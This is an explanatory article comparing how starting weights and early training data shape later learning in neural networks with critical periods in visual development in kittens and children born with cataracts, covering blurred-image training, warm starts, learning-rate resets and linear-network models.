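# How starting weights and early experience affect later learning in neural networks and brains

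## What it means for early experience to limit later learning

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights usually start at random values, and training changes them a little at a time until the network's errors are small. A brain also starts with some wiring and changes it with experience, though through different mechanisms. In both, later learning builds on the state left by the starting point and early experience. Researchers have reported cases, in networks and in animals and children, where a poor start or unusual early data did damage that later learning did not repair. They have also reported cases with no lasting harm, and a few where the early experience helped. Comparing these cases requires some vocabulary and a careful definition of damage.

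### How a network learns

Training lowers the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is. A common choice is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. The standard method, gradient descent, is like walking down a mountain in fog by repeatedly feeling which way the ground slopes down most steeply and taking a short step that way. This comparison comes from Boston University's introductory lecture *Neural Networks I*, which also works through one step by hand. Its network has four adjustable numbers and outputs −2 where the right answer is 0, so the loss is 2 (half of the squared error). Calculus gives a slope for each of the four numbers. For the first weight the slope is 4, so raising that weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.04, and training should therefore lower the weight. The size of the change is the slope times the learning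 rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first weight drops by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, from 1 to 0.8. After the other three numbers change by the same rule, the output is −0.935 and the loss is 0.437. Real training runs repeat this step many thousands of times, each time on a different handful of examples.

The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed use the same data and the same training rules. Test accuracy is the share of right answers a network gives on examples it did not train on. Large models usually go through pretraining, a long first phase of training on broad data, and then fine-tuning, a shorter phase on a narrower task. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, which is one reason the effects of starting weights and early data are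 hard to separate.

### Plasticity, forgetting and critical periods

Plasticity is the ability of a network or a brain to learn from new data, given what it has already learned. Suppose a network trains on English and then on French. If its English gets worse, that is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning. If it learns French less well than it would have with less prior training, that is loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measures loss of plasticity as a decline in how much a model can improve on new data within a fixed amount of training. Fixing the amount of training is sensible in practice, but a model that fails the test may only be learning slowly.

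According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), a network whose ability to learn has declined may fail to fit new training examples, or it may fit them but do badly on inputs it has not seen. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss of plasticity is highly sensitive to how abruptly the data change, and most standard tests switch tasks all at once.

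Biologists have two older terms for a related idea. In a sensitive period, experience has an unusually strong effect, though later experience can still partly change the result. In a critical period, missing or distorted experience leaves a lasting impairment. CUNY's textbook chapter *Sensitive and Critical Periods of Development* treats critical periods as sensitive periods whose effects may be irreversible. *Prenatal influences on postnatal neuroplasticity* distinguishes the two by how much plasticity remains afterwards, with almost none left after a critical period and some after a sensitive period. Language may involve both. People can learn new languages well into adulthood, but without early exposure they permanently lose the ability to tell certain speech sounds apart, as Gorzek and Trachtenberg explain in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* (2025). Definitions vary between authors,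 as *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* notes for vision research, so the word "critical" in a title is not evidence that the damage is irreversible.

The broadest term is path dependence, the degree to which a learner's final state depends on its starting state and the order of its experience, as well as on the total data. Path dependence is not necessarily harmful. Researchers disagree about how path-dependent ordinary networks are.

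### Three things a lasting effect can mean

Early experience could have a lasting effect on a learner in three ways. The learner may never become accurate, however much good data it gets later. It may become accurate but take longer to do so. Or it may become just as accurate as a learner without that experience, but perform the task using different internal computations.

Different limits matter to different people. A doctor treating a child cares most about whether early experience has made some later learning impossible. Someone paying for computing time cares about whether it has made learning slower. Someone studying how a trained network works cares about whether it has led the network to a different solution. Test accuracy can't show this, because two networks can give identical answers with quite different weights.

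In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a learner can never learn something or would only learn it more slowly. Every experiment stops at some point, so "never" usually means "not within the training that anyone tried".

### A learner for which order does not matter

In some cases, the order of experience has no effect on what a learner ends up believing. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, and the learner is Bayesian, meaning that it follows the rules of probability exactly. It starts with a prior, which is a spread of belief over all possible values of p. After each toss, it multiplies its belief in each value by the chance that value gave to the result, which is p for heads and 1 − p for tails, and then rescales so that the total is 1. After three heads and one tail, the overall multiplier before rescaling is p³(1 − p), whatever order the tosses came in.

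With a uniform prior, meaning equal belief in every value of p, the coin's probability of heads, the average estimate of p after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose two learners each see three heads and one tail. If the tail comes last, the estimates after each toss are 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 2/3. If it comes first, they are 1/3, 1/2, 3/5 and 2/3. The learners' estimates differ after each of the first three tosses but are equal after the fourth.

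The prior also affects the estimate, but its effect shrinks as tosses accumulate. Suppose a learner's prior counts for as much as 100 earlier tosses, only 10 of them heads. Three heads and a tail move its estimate only from 0.1 to 0.125. After 10,000 tosses with 7,500 heads, its estimate is 0.744, compared with 0.750 for the learner with the uniform prior. *Essays on Learning and Induction* states the condition for this convergence, which is that the learners must agree on which events have probability zero. A learner convinced that the coin cannot favour heads gives probability zero to every p above one half, and these probabilities stay at zero because updating only multiplies them. The same 10,000 tosses bring its estimate to just under one half, and no further tosses can raise it above that limit.

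The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that the general theorems behind this show only that two such learners must be *certain* that their opinions will merge in the long run. Their opinions might not actually merge, or might take too long to do so.

Real learners violate nearly all of these assumptions. A network has a single setting of its weights, which training adjusts, rather than a belief about every possible p. A brain's plasticity changes with age, whereas the Bayesian applies the same exact rule to every toss. A child's surroundings change, unlike the coin, and so does a network's data when it moves from pretraining to fine-tuning. Some learners' choices also affect what they see next, while the Bayesian's beliefs have no effect on the tosses.

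Even the simplest gradient descent breaks the rule that order doesn't matter. Suppose a network is a single number, its estimate of p, which starts at 0.5. After each toss it moves halfway towards the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. This is gradient descent on half the squared error, at a learning rate of 0.5. Three heads and then a tail take the estimate to 0.47, while a tail and then three heads take it to 0.91. The latest toss has the most influence, and the influence of every earlier toss halves with each new one. This is more like catastrophic forgetting than early damage. For early experience to limit later learning, something has to stop later data from overwriting it.

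### A network with two weights

One more weight is enough to supply that something. Let the network have one input x and two weights in a row, a and b, so that its output is a·b·x, and let the right answer be x itself. Every pair with ab = 1 is perfect: (1, 1), (2, ½), (−1, −1) and endlessly many others. Taking x = 1 for simplicity, the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solve this case exactly for steps so small that they blend into continuous motion. The weights then move according to

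da/dt = b(1 − ab)  and  db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. Multiplying the left equation by 2a and the right one by 2b gives the rates of change of a² and b², which are both 2ab(1 − ab). Since a² and b² always change by the same amount, the difference a² − b² keeps its starting value, however much data the network trains on.

The difference a² − b² keeps its starting value, c, throughout training, and this determines where training finishes. A run that reaches ab = 1 must also satisfy a² − b² = c, so it ends with a² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)). The gap 1 − ab shrinks at a relative rate of a² + b², so learning is slow when the weights are small. The table shows four runs, with time in the units of the equations.

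| Start (a, b) | a² − b² | End (a, b) | Time until ab = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | (1, 1) | 6.9 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 1.1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | never |
| (1.001, −1) | 0.002 | very near (1, 1) | 9.6 |

These three runs show all three outcomes. The run from (0.01, 0.01) becomes accurate slowly. The run from (2, 0) gets there in about a sixth of the time and by a different route, with one weight roughly doubling the input and the other roughly halving it. Both finished networks give the same output for any input. The run from exactly (1, −1) never learns. Its weights stay equal and opposite and shrink together towards zero, where every slope is zero, so the loss falls from 2 to ½ and stays there.

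This "never" depends on the exact starting weights, though. Nudging the first weight to 1.001 makes the network stay near (0, 0) for a while and then move towards (1, 1). Nudging the second weight to −1.001 instead takes it close to (−1, −1), which computes the same function. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studies a slightly larger version of this network and finds that all starts except a vanishingly small set reach a perfect fit. Rounding error may be enough to free a stuck network. In *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019), a simulation that in theory should have settled at zero moved away again, probably because of numerical errors. But at time 3, the stuck run and the nudged run both give outputs within about 0.001 of zero, so their outputs don't show which one is about to recover.

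Two networks that give the same output for every input can still learn a new task at different speeds because of the weights they had before training. If the right answer changes from x to 2x after training, the new gap closes at a rate that starts at a² + b², which is 2 for the network at (1, 1) and about 4.5 for the one at (2.06, 0.49).

It is less clear how much of this carries over to real training. Wendin and Altafini note that with steps of ordinary size, the difference a² − b² stays only approximately fixed. Weight decay, a common training rule that steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, removes this trace of the start. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that under weight decay, differences of this kind shrink exponentially in a much wider family of networks. But larger networks have further ways of getting stuck. Many contain units that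 output zero whenever their input is negative. In the four-number network from Boston University, flipping the sign of the input makes the one such unit output zero, and no correction passes back through it, however wrong the network's output is. A unit that outputs zero on every example gets no correction.

### Where a training run keeps its history

In the two-weight network, the weights store the whole training history. An ordinary training run keeps some of it elsewhere. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) sorts these stores by how long they last and whether an experimenter can reset them. The optimiser, the routine that turns slopes into steps, usually keeps running averages of past slopes, which fade quickly. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the influence of any one slope halves in about 7 steps, and at 99.9% it halves in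 about 700. The order of the data has an effect for longer, over a full pass through the dataset or more. Some training methods add other stores, such as a queue of recently processed examples or a slow-moving average copy of the network.

An experimenter can clear or record most of these, but not the effect of the order in which the network saw its examples. A step on example A and then on example B can leave the network with different weights than a step on B and then on A, and that difference is stored only in the weights. Resetting everything else can therefore show whether a problem lies in the weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cleared the optimiser every time their language models moved on to a new language, and the models still became worse at learning, so the problem was in the weights rather than in stale optimiser averages.

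## Networks first trained on blurred images, and kittens with one eye covered

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found the best-known case of early experience doing lasting damage. In the early 1960s they sewed shut one eye of newborn kittens and later recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. In a normal cat, about 84% of these cells respond to either eye, according to Mitchell and Maurer's *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (2022). *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that after at least a month of closure from birth, over 98% of the cells did not respond to the reopened eye. Three months of closure had no effect on the one adult cat they tested.

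In his lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, Wiesel explains why he and Hubel closed kittens' eyelids. Raising kittens in total darkness is difficult, while a closed lid lets in some light but no shapes. Blocking shapes was enough because cells in the cortex respond to contours and hardly at all to overall brightness. Hubel and Wiesel left the other eye open for comparison. When they closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both eyes. If disuse alone had silenced the cells, closing both eyes should have done at least as much harm as closing one. They concluded that the two eyes compete for cells, and that a closed eye loses cells to an open one.

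The effect of closing one eye depends heavily on the kitten's age. In 1970 Hubel and Wiesel placed the vulnerable period between the fourth week of life and the end of the third month. Later researchers closed an eye for a fixed time, such as 10 to 12 days, in kittens of different ages. Mitchell and Maurer combine four such data sets and conclude that vulnerability begins in the second week, peaks at four to five weeks and disappears at about one year. They also warn that the evidence is thin. Hubel and Wiesel's end point rests on one cat, which had 16 months to recover before anyone examined it, and the one-year figure rests largely on four cats that first had an eye closed at 12 months.

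Even within a single cell, different properties become fixed at different ages. Nigel Daw and colleagues covered one eye of each kitten while it watched contours moving in one direction, then switched both the covered eye and the direction of motion. Most cells ended up responding to the eye that was open last but to the direction the kitten saw first.

A kitten at first behaves as if blind in the reopened eye. Its sight then improves over several weeks, more slowly and less completely after a longer closure. Covering the good eye helps if done early. In one experiment, covering it for nine weeks, starting at five weeks of age, switched the cortex's responses entirely to the previously closed eye, while the same treatment starting at 14 weeks had no effect. The switch often impaired the good eye's vision. Covering the good eye for only 50% to 70% of each day gave kittens normally sharp vision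 in both eyes.

The human counterpart is amblyopia, poor vision in one eye after a childhood cataract, a squint or a difference in focus between the eyes. A dense cataract in one eye does the least lasting harm if surgeons remove it in the first six to eight weeks of life, but a cataract that begins at any time in about the first ten years can reduce sharpness of vision. Some of the damage appears late. With extensive patching of the good eye, the treated eye's vision can be as sharp as normal at age one but fall behind from about age two.

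Amblyopia can improve in some adults, although doctors long believed it was untreatable after about the age of seven. Some adults who lose the use of their good eye then see better with the weak one, which suggests that the weak eye's connections had remained but were suppressed by activity from the good eye. Training and video games also improve some adults' vision, typically by one or two lines on an eye chart in small studies and by less in randomised trials.

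### How brains close the window, and what reopens it

The usual explanation is that the window opens when a class of fast-firing inhibitory cells (nerve cells that reduce the activity of others) matures. Until then, on this account, vision has little effect on the cortex. Consistent with this, drugs that strengthen inhibition seem to make the window open earlier.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg argue that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, so no critical period begins later. They think researchers missed this because they measured the balance between the cortex's responses to the two eyes. In very young mice, closing the eye on the opposite side of the head from the cortex being measured stunts that cortex's response to the *open* eye, which would normally be catching up at that age. The balance therefore looks normal for a young animal even though its vision and cortex are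 developing abnormally. In their view, inhibition makes changes last. A sudden loss of vision briefly weakens inhibition, and connections can change until it recovers.

There is less dispute that the critical period ends. At the connections that bring visual signals into the cortex, experience gradually reduces the number of NMDA receptors, proteins that those connections need in order to change. The brain also produces molecules that limit plasticity, which researchers call molecular brakes. Some are proteins in the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, others form nets around inhibitory cells, and one, Lynx1, dampens a chemical signalling system. Mice that lack the receptor NgR1 in one layer of the visual cortex keep juvenile levels of plasticity as adults.

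Researchers have reopened the critical period in adult animals in several ways. Transplanting immature inhibitory cells into adult mice started a new critical period about 34 days later, when the transplanted cells had reached the age at which a mouse's own cells are thought to start the first one. Ten days of total darkness restored normally sharp vision to young amblyopic kittens within about a week. The treatment abruptly stopped working in cats at about six months of age, but it works in adult rats.

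Silencing a retina with an anaesthetic seems to produce longer-lasting recovery from amblyopia than covering an eye. *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period* reported durable recovery after silencing the good eye at ages when covering it no longer had a durable effect. In November 2025, Mark Bear's laboratory reported that silencing the *weak* eye of adult mice for two days brought its input to the cortex roughly level with the good eye's a week later. MIT News' *MIT study shows how vision can be rebooted in adults with amblyopia* describes the likely mechanism. With one retina silent, cells in the relay station between eye and cortex fire in synchronised bursts, much as they do before birth. When the researchers deleted a calcium channel that the bursts depend on, silencing the good eye no longer helped.

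No one has yet shown that this works in people. In Live Science's *Injecting anesthetic into a 'lazy eye' may correct it, early study suggests*, an outside expert said that earlier remedies in mice had failed to produce significant improvements in humans, though he noted that silencing had produced similar results in monkeys. The brakes also act outside vision. In *Lynx1 suppression reopens the window for effective rehabilitation after stroke in mice*, Nakanishi, Itokazu and colleagues (2026) extended the period in which retraining restores movement.

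Treatment is also a form of experience, and a poor first attempt may make later treatment less effective. Mitchell, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of prior brief occlusion therapy*, gave six amblyopic kittens a very short period of patching before a much longer one. These kittens recovered less sharpness of vision than seven that had only the long treatment. The result is tentative because the study had so few animals, but in some trials, children whose earlier treatment had failed also improved less.

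### Networks trained on blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, asked whether a network without this biology could also have a critical period. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image to 8×8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail. They trained the network on these blurred images for the first t₀ epochs (passes through the training set), then on clean images for 160 more epochs, the same number they gave a network trained only on clean images.

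If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of the network trained without blur. The team then followed the kitten experiments by blurring the images for 40 epochs at different points in training. Blur did the most harm when it began near epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and it did little or no harm late in training.

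Other kinds of bad data did less damage. Networks that started on upside-down images, or with the class labels shuffled among the classes, recovered quickly once they were trained on correct data. Replacing every image with pure noise did some lasting harm, but less than blur. The team argues that this is because noise carries no information about photographs, while blurred images carry some and lead the network to rely on coarse shapes. In support of this, the network's first layer contained only smooth patterns after long training on blurred images, and training on clean images did not add the finely detailed patterns that a normal network develops. However, *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) treats early blur as possibly helpful for some purposes.

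The effect also appeared in a ResNet, a type of network with shortcuts that carry corrections back to the early layers, and in a simpler network that classified handwritten digits. Adding layers made the effect stronger.

### Fisher information

To explain the window, Achille and colleagues measured Fisher information, which describes how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. If one weight changes by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the old and new predicted probabilities, is about ½Fδ², where F is the Fisher information for that weight. F is the average squared slope of a label's log-probability with respect to the weight, with labels drawn at random according to the network's own predictions. Adding up F over all the weights gives a single number for the network.

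In normal training this number rose steeply at first, then fell while test accuracy was still rising, but more slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. Achille and colleagues interpreted the rise as the network building strong connections, and the fall as consolidation, in which it discards what it doesn't need and becomes hard to reorganise. A normal network relied mostly on its middle layers, whereas one trained on blurred images until epoch 100 relied on its top layers, even after the blur ended. When the blur ended early, the network partly shifted back to its middle layers.

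The layer measurements are good evidence that blur leads to a different internal arrangement. The evidence that the fall in Fisher information causes the window to close is weaker. Suppose a network has a single weight w and gives an image the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) of being a cat. Its Fisher information F is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when w = 0 and p = 0.5 to about 0.018 when w = 4 and p is about 0.98. So Fisher information can fall simply because predictions become more confident. It also fell while several other things were changing, including the learning rate.

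### Starting on half the data

Training first on clean data can do similar harm, which is more surprising because blurred images are obviously bad data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on a random half of a dataset until they stopped improving, and then on all of it. Engineers call this a warm start, and it seems to save computation for a company whose data grow every day. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-10 images held back from training. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

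| Model and training method | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 40.5 | 39.6 |

The warm-started ResNets fitted their training images as well as the fresh ones did, but they were less accurate on new images. Even a few epochs of training on the half dataset lowered that accuracy somewhat. On an easier dataset of house numbers, the ResNet trained with Adam lost almost no accuracy (93.6% against 93.5%).

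Logistic regression, which has only one layer of weights, was barely affected. Its loss has a single valley, so training heads toward the same weights from any start. Deeper networks have many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, just as any pair with ab = 1 does in the two-weight network, but in a real network these sets can give different results on new images.

Ash and Adams ran these comparisons at a small fixed learning rate, 0.001. At larger rates, some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights. They had apparently forgotten the first phase, so the warm start had no benefit. A faster fix, which Ash and Adams call "shrink and perturb", is to multiply all the weights by a number between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise before the new data arrive.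 Warm-started networks treated this way did as well as fresh ones and still took less time to train.

### Resetting the learning rate

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested blur and warm starts in the same set-up and reproduced both effects. When he reset the learning rate to its starting value as the clean or complete data arrived, the warm-start gap and most of the blur gap disappeared.

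The training schedule probably explains this. Pawlak's ResNet, like the one that Achille and colleagues used, started with a learning rate of 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.97 after every epoch. After 100 epochs the rate is 0.1 × 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.005, so a network that sees its first clean image then learns from it in steps about a twentieth of the original size. Every network in the blur experiment got 160 clean epochs, but those that started them later had lower learning rates. Adding up the learning rate over those epochs gives a rough idea of how much each network could change.

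| Blur ends after epoch | Learning rate when clean images begin | Sum of rates over 160 clean epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.16 |

Achille and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and still found a critical period, on a longer time scale. But they set that rate at 0.001, whereas their main network started at 0.05 and didn't reach 0.001 until about epoch 128. The control shows that early blur can do damage without any fall in the learning rate. It doesn't test whether larger steps would have repaired the damage, and Pawlak's result suggests that they mostly would have. He also found that networks recovered better when the rate after the reset was higher, and that restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur made matters worse.

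Achille and colleagues report that a learning rate of 0.001 is large enough for training to converge, so small steps were adequate for learning from random weights but not for undoing the effects of early training on blurred images.

Growing weights can also slow learning, even when the learning rate is constant. Many networks rescale each layer's output, so doubling all the weights in a layer leaves the rescaled output unchanged. For such networks, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* defines an effective learning rate, which for plain gradient descent is the ordinary rate divided by the squared size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter. In the paper's experiments, networks trained first on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it. Raising the learning rate again at the switch brought all three to the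 same accuracy, but only if the researchers also kept the weights from growing.

This may explain why the critical period in the blur experiments was shorter and sharper without weight decay, and longer with more of it. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows training and holds back the upper layers. But weight decay also limits the growth of the weights and so keeps the effective learning rate up, which would also lengthen the critical period. Their results don't separate the two explanations.

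Most of the damage that looked permanent therefore seems to be reversible, but not with small steps. There is no agreed explanation for the part of the blur gap that remained after the reset. Pawlak also reports that one kind of damage responds less well to changes in the learning rate. When he blurred only some of the ten classes, the finished network often mistook images from the clean classes for members of the blurred ones. This damage is easy to miss because overall accuracy can stay high.

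### Critical periods in linear networks

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found critical periods in simple networks trained at a constant and adequate learning rate, which suggests that the learning rate does not explain everything. In a linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The two-weight network is the smallest deep example. Linear networks have no units that get stuck at zero, and their equations are simple enough to follow by hand.

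One model has two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add together. If one pathway is blocked early in training, the other learns the task alone. Only error drives learning, and little or none remains when the block ends, so the blocked pathway then learns little or nothing. A block late in training has almost no effect, because both pathways have already learned part of the task.

Depth makes the contest more lopsided. Let Kₐ and K_b be the strengths of the two pathways and s the total strength that the task requires. If each pathway has D layers with equal weights, the equations reduce to

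dK/dt = D · K^(2 − 2/D) · (s − Kₐ − K_b)

for either pathway. Suppose s = 1, both pathways start at 0.01, and pathway b is blocked until a reaches 0.5. With one layer, the equation gives both pathways equal additions from then on, so they share the remaining 0.49 and b ends at 0.255. With two layers, both grow by the same *percentage*. Pathway a is 50 times stronger when the block ends and stays 50 times stronger, which leaves b with 0.02. With three layers the stronger pathway grows by a larger percentage than the weaker one, and b ends at about 0.012.

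The whole network gives the right output in all three cases, but its history affects which pathway produces it. Testing pathway b alone would reveal the difference, roughly as an optician tests the weaker eye by covering the good one.

The model also reproduces a more specific result from biology. In 1972 Rainer Guillery closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small patch of the retina in the other. The closure weakened the closed eye's pathway everywhere except in the part of the visual field that the damaged patch would have served. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway in the model and permanently removed one feature from the other, the blocked pathway later learned only that feature.

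Another of their models, which fills in the missing entries of a 100×100 table, showed a lasting loss of accuracy. Every row of the table is a mixture of the same five hidden patterns. A network trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 entries could usually predict the rest. But if it first trained for long enough on a different table with ten patterns, it did worse on the five-pattern table, even after 30,000 further epochs at a constant learning rate. It kept some of the old patterns, which helped it fit the entries it was trained on but made its predictions of the others less accurate.

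This harm depended on the data as well as on depth. Training first on a table of two patterns did no damage. Training first on ten patterns also did none when the network later saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries, because that was enough data to rule out what remained from the first table. A one-layer version showed no effect of history, but only because it treats each entry separately and never learns anything about the missing ones. So early training did lasting harm when the later data was consistent with several answers, which may be why half of CIFAR-10 is a worse start than half of an easier dataset.

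### How similar the mechanisms are

The comparison between kittens and networks in the work of Achille and colleagues is looser than their strikingly similar curves suggest. They set out to imitate cataracts, but found too little animal data on cataracts to draw a curve, so they used kittens with one eye closed instead. The blurred network has only one stream of input, so it has no counterpart to the competition between the eyes, which is the main reason closing one eye does so much damage. The two-pathway model is a much better match on this point, and Guillery's result is a real test that it passes. Even so, the model learns from the difference between its output and a known right answer, and a kitten's cortex receives no such answers.

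Achille and colleagues also suggest that the biological loss of plasticity may be a consequence of how learning organises a network, rather than the cause of the critical period. The blur experiments are weak support for this, because a falling learning rate affects a network roughly as molecular brakes affect a brain, and raising the rate again undoes most of the harm. The linear networks are stronger support, because early data had a lasting effect on them without any brake. Brains may well be limited both by molecular brakes and by the lasting effects of early learning, but the success of transplanting cells and of removing NgR1 shows that the brakes are a large part of the cause in mice.

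Two other parallels are doubtful. Achille and colleagues compare the fall in Fisher information to the pruning of surplus connections in the growing brain, citing data from macaques. But according to The Transmitter's *Rethinking how neural activity sculpts critical periods*, newer imaging shows that the number of connections in the visual cortex falls during the critical period in primates but rises in mice, which also have critical periods. Achille and colleagues also compare training on noise to raising kittens in the dark, since both do less harm than distorted vision. But according to *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, closing an eyelid replaces normal signals with something close to noise, and this noise rapidly weakens the connections, while complete silence does not.

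Blur did the most harm to the networks during their phase of fastest learning, but Mitchell and Maurer find no such rule in people. Sharpness of vision reaches adult levels by about age seven, yet a cataract can still damage it until about ten. A cataract that begins after the first year of life does not harm the ability to see the overall direction of many moving dots, even though that ability keeps improving until about twelve.

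## Children who gained sight late, and networks trained from blurred to clear images

Some babies are born with cataracts so dense that no image forms on either retina. Surgeons can replace the clouded lenses with implants or contact lenses, so the child goes from almost no vision to useful vision on a known date. Both eyes were equally deprived, so the competition between the eyes that did so much damage in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens is unlikely to explain any lasting harm.

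Daphne Maurer and her colleagues in Canada followed children who had this surgery within nine months of birth. Maurer (2017), in *Critical periods re-examined*, reports that within ten minutes of their first focused sight, these babies saw only about as sharply as newborns, so growing older had not sharpened their vision. After one hour of looking around, their vision had measurably improved, and by their first birthday almost all were within the normal range.

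The patients stopped improving at around the age of two, whereas children with normal eyes go on to improve by about a factor of four before they turn seven. A study that ended before the two groups diverged would have suggested a full recovery. The shortfall seems to be permanent, and it appeared even in children who had missed only the first two months of sight. Maurer, Catherine Mondloch and Terri Lewis call this a sleeper effect, which *Sleeper effects* (2007) defines as a permanent deficit, due to missing early experience, in an ability that normally emerges much later. Babies can't see fine detail at two months, but a child who sees no shapes during those months will later see fine detail less well than other people.

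### Abilities that recover and abilities that don't

Sensitivity to global motion, the overall direction in which many small things are moving, is impaired even more. In the standard test, some dots on a screen drift in one direction while the rest move at random. Adults with normal sight can tell the direction when about 8% of the dots move together, but adults who had cataracts in both eyes from birth need at least 40%. This is another sleeper effect, because babies show no sensitivity to the direction of motion in their first two months. Patients whose cataracts developed after birth have normal thresholds, even if this happened before their first birthday.

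People born with a cataract in only one eye do better on this test than those born with two, although the affected eye usually sees less sharply. Mitchell and Maurer point out that this is hard to explain if damage to the primary visual cortex simply passes up to the areas that depend on it. Maurer suspects that other senses take over part of the visual cortex while both eyes are blocked. In brain scans of patients who had two cataracts, some visual areas respond to sounds, as they do in people blind from birth. One working eye may be enough to prevent this takeover. If so, some of the harm comes from competition between the senses.

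The pattern is more selective for faces. The Canadian patients can tell a face from a scrambled picture as accurately as anyone, recognise most facial expressions, and distinguish two people by the shape of the eyes or mouth. But even as adults they are poor at using small differences in the spacing of the features, and they remember faces less well. They also have trouble with holistic processing, or taking in a face as a whole rather than part by part. They do as well as other people on monkey faces, houses and upside-down human faces, where other people have no special expertise either. De Heering and Maurer note that deficits in face processing occur even in patients who missed only the first month or two of sight.

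Maurer observes that the abilities that survive early visual deprivation are those already present in rough form at birth. In *Infant face preferences after binocular visual deprivation*, Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues tested seven babies within an hour of their first focused sight. The babies preferred to look at three squares arranged like the features of a face over the same squares upside down. Newborns also have this preference, but babies of the patients' age with normal sight did not show it.

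A person can perform a task normally even when their brain processes it differently. When adult patients decided whether black-and-white patterns were faces, they were as accurate as other adults and almost as fast, but their brains' electrical responses were much larger. In a related task, the responses were larger in patients who had been without sight for longer. Two neural networks can similarly give the same answers through different internal computations.

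Brain structure also differs. Feng, Collignon and colleagues (2021), in *Brief Postnatal Visual Deprivation Triggers Long-Lasting Interactive Structural and Functional Reorganization*, scanned 11 adults who had gone without patterned sight for their first 65 to 283 days. Parts of their visual cortex were thicker than in 24 people with normal sight, and frontal areas also differed. The cortex normally thins during childhood, perhaps because experience prunes unused connections, so the extra thickness may reflect less pruning. The sample is small, and the thickness analysis did not correct for the number of places it compared.

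Children in poorer countries often wait years for eye surgery. Naveh, Attias and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-level understanding of social scenes requires early visual experience*, studied 28 Ethiopian children who had their operations between the ages of 4 and 15. Twenty-four of them viewed scenes of two people, such as an argument or a dance, and judged whether each was friendly or aggressive. As a group they did better than chance, but they scored 17 to 18 percentage points below Ethiopian children with normal sight. The team had blurred the pictures for the comparison children so that they saw less sharply than any of the patients, so poor eyesight at the time of the test doesn't explain the gap.

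The team then tested simpler skills that might explain the difficulty. Almost all of the patients could tell whether two figures faced each other, though as a group they made more mistakes than the comparison children. They could see which way a walking figure made of dots was heading, but needed it to turn about 9 degrees from straight ahead, compared with about 4 degrees for children with normal sight. They were about 19 points worse at telling an angry posture from a fearful one. Naveh and colleagues suspect that the patients have a general problem combining several subtle cues, rather than a specific problem understanding social life.

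Everyday practice did not seem to help. Sixteen of the children repeated the social test 10 to 25 months later and did no better. Age at surgery made no detectable difference either, which might mean that the sensitive period ends before the age of four. But only two of the children had surgery before the age of eight, so the study provides little evidence on this. All these patients also have constant jerky eye movements, which could explain part of the deficit.

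Deliberate training may do more than everyday experience. In a Canadian study, seven adults born with cataracts in both eyes played a shooting game for 40 hours over four weeks. Their sharpness of vision and their perception of global motion and upright faces improved, though no patient reached normal levels on any measure. Depth perception and peripheral vision did not change measurably.

### A missed window, or a start that was too sharp

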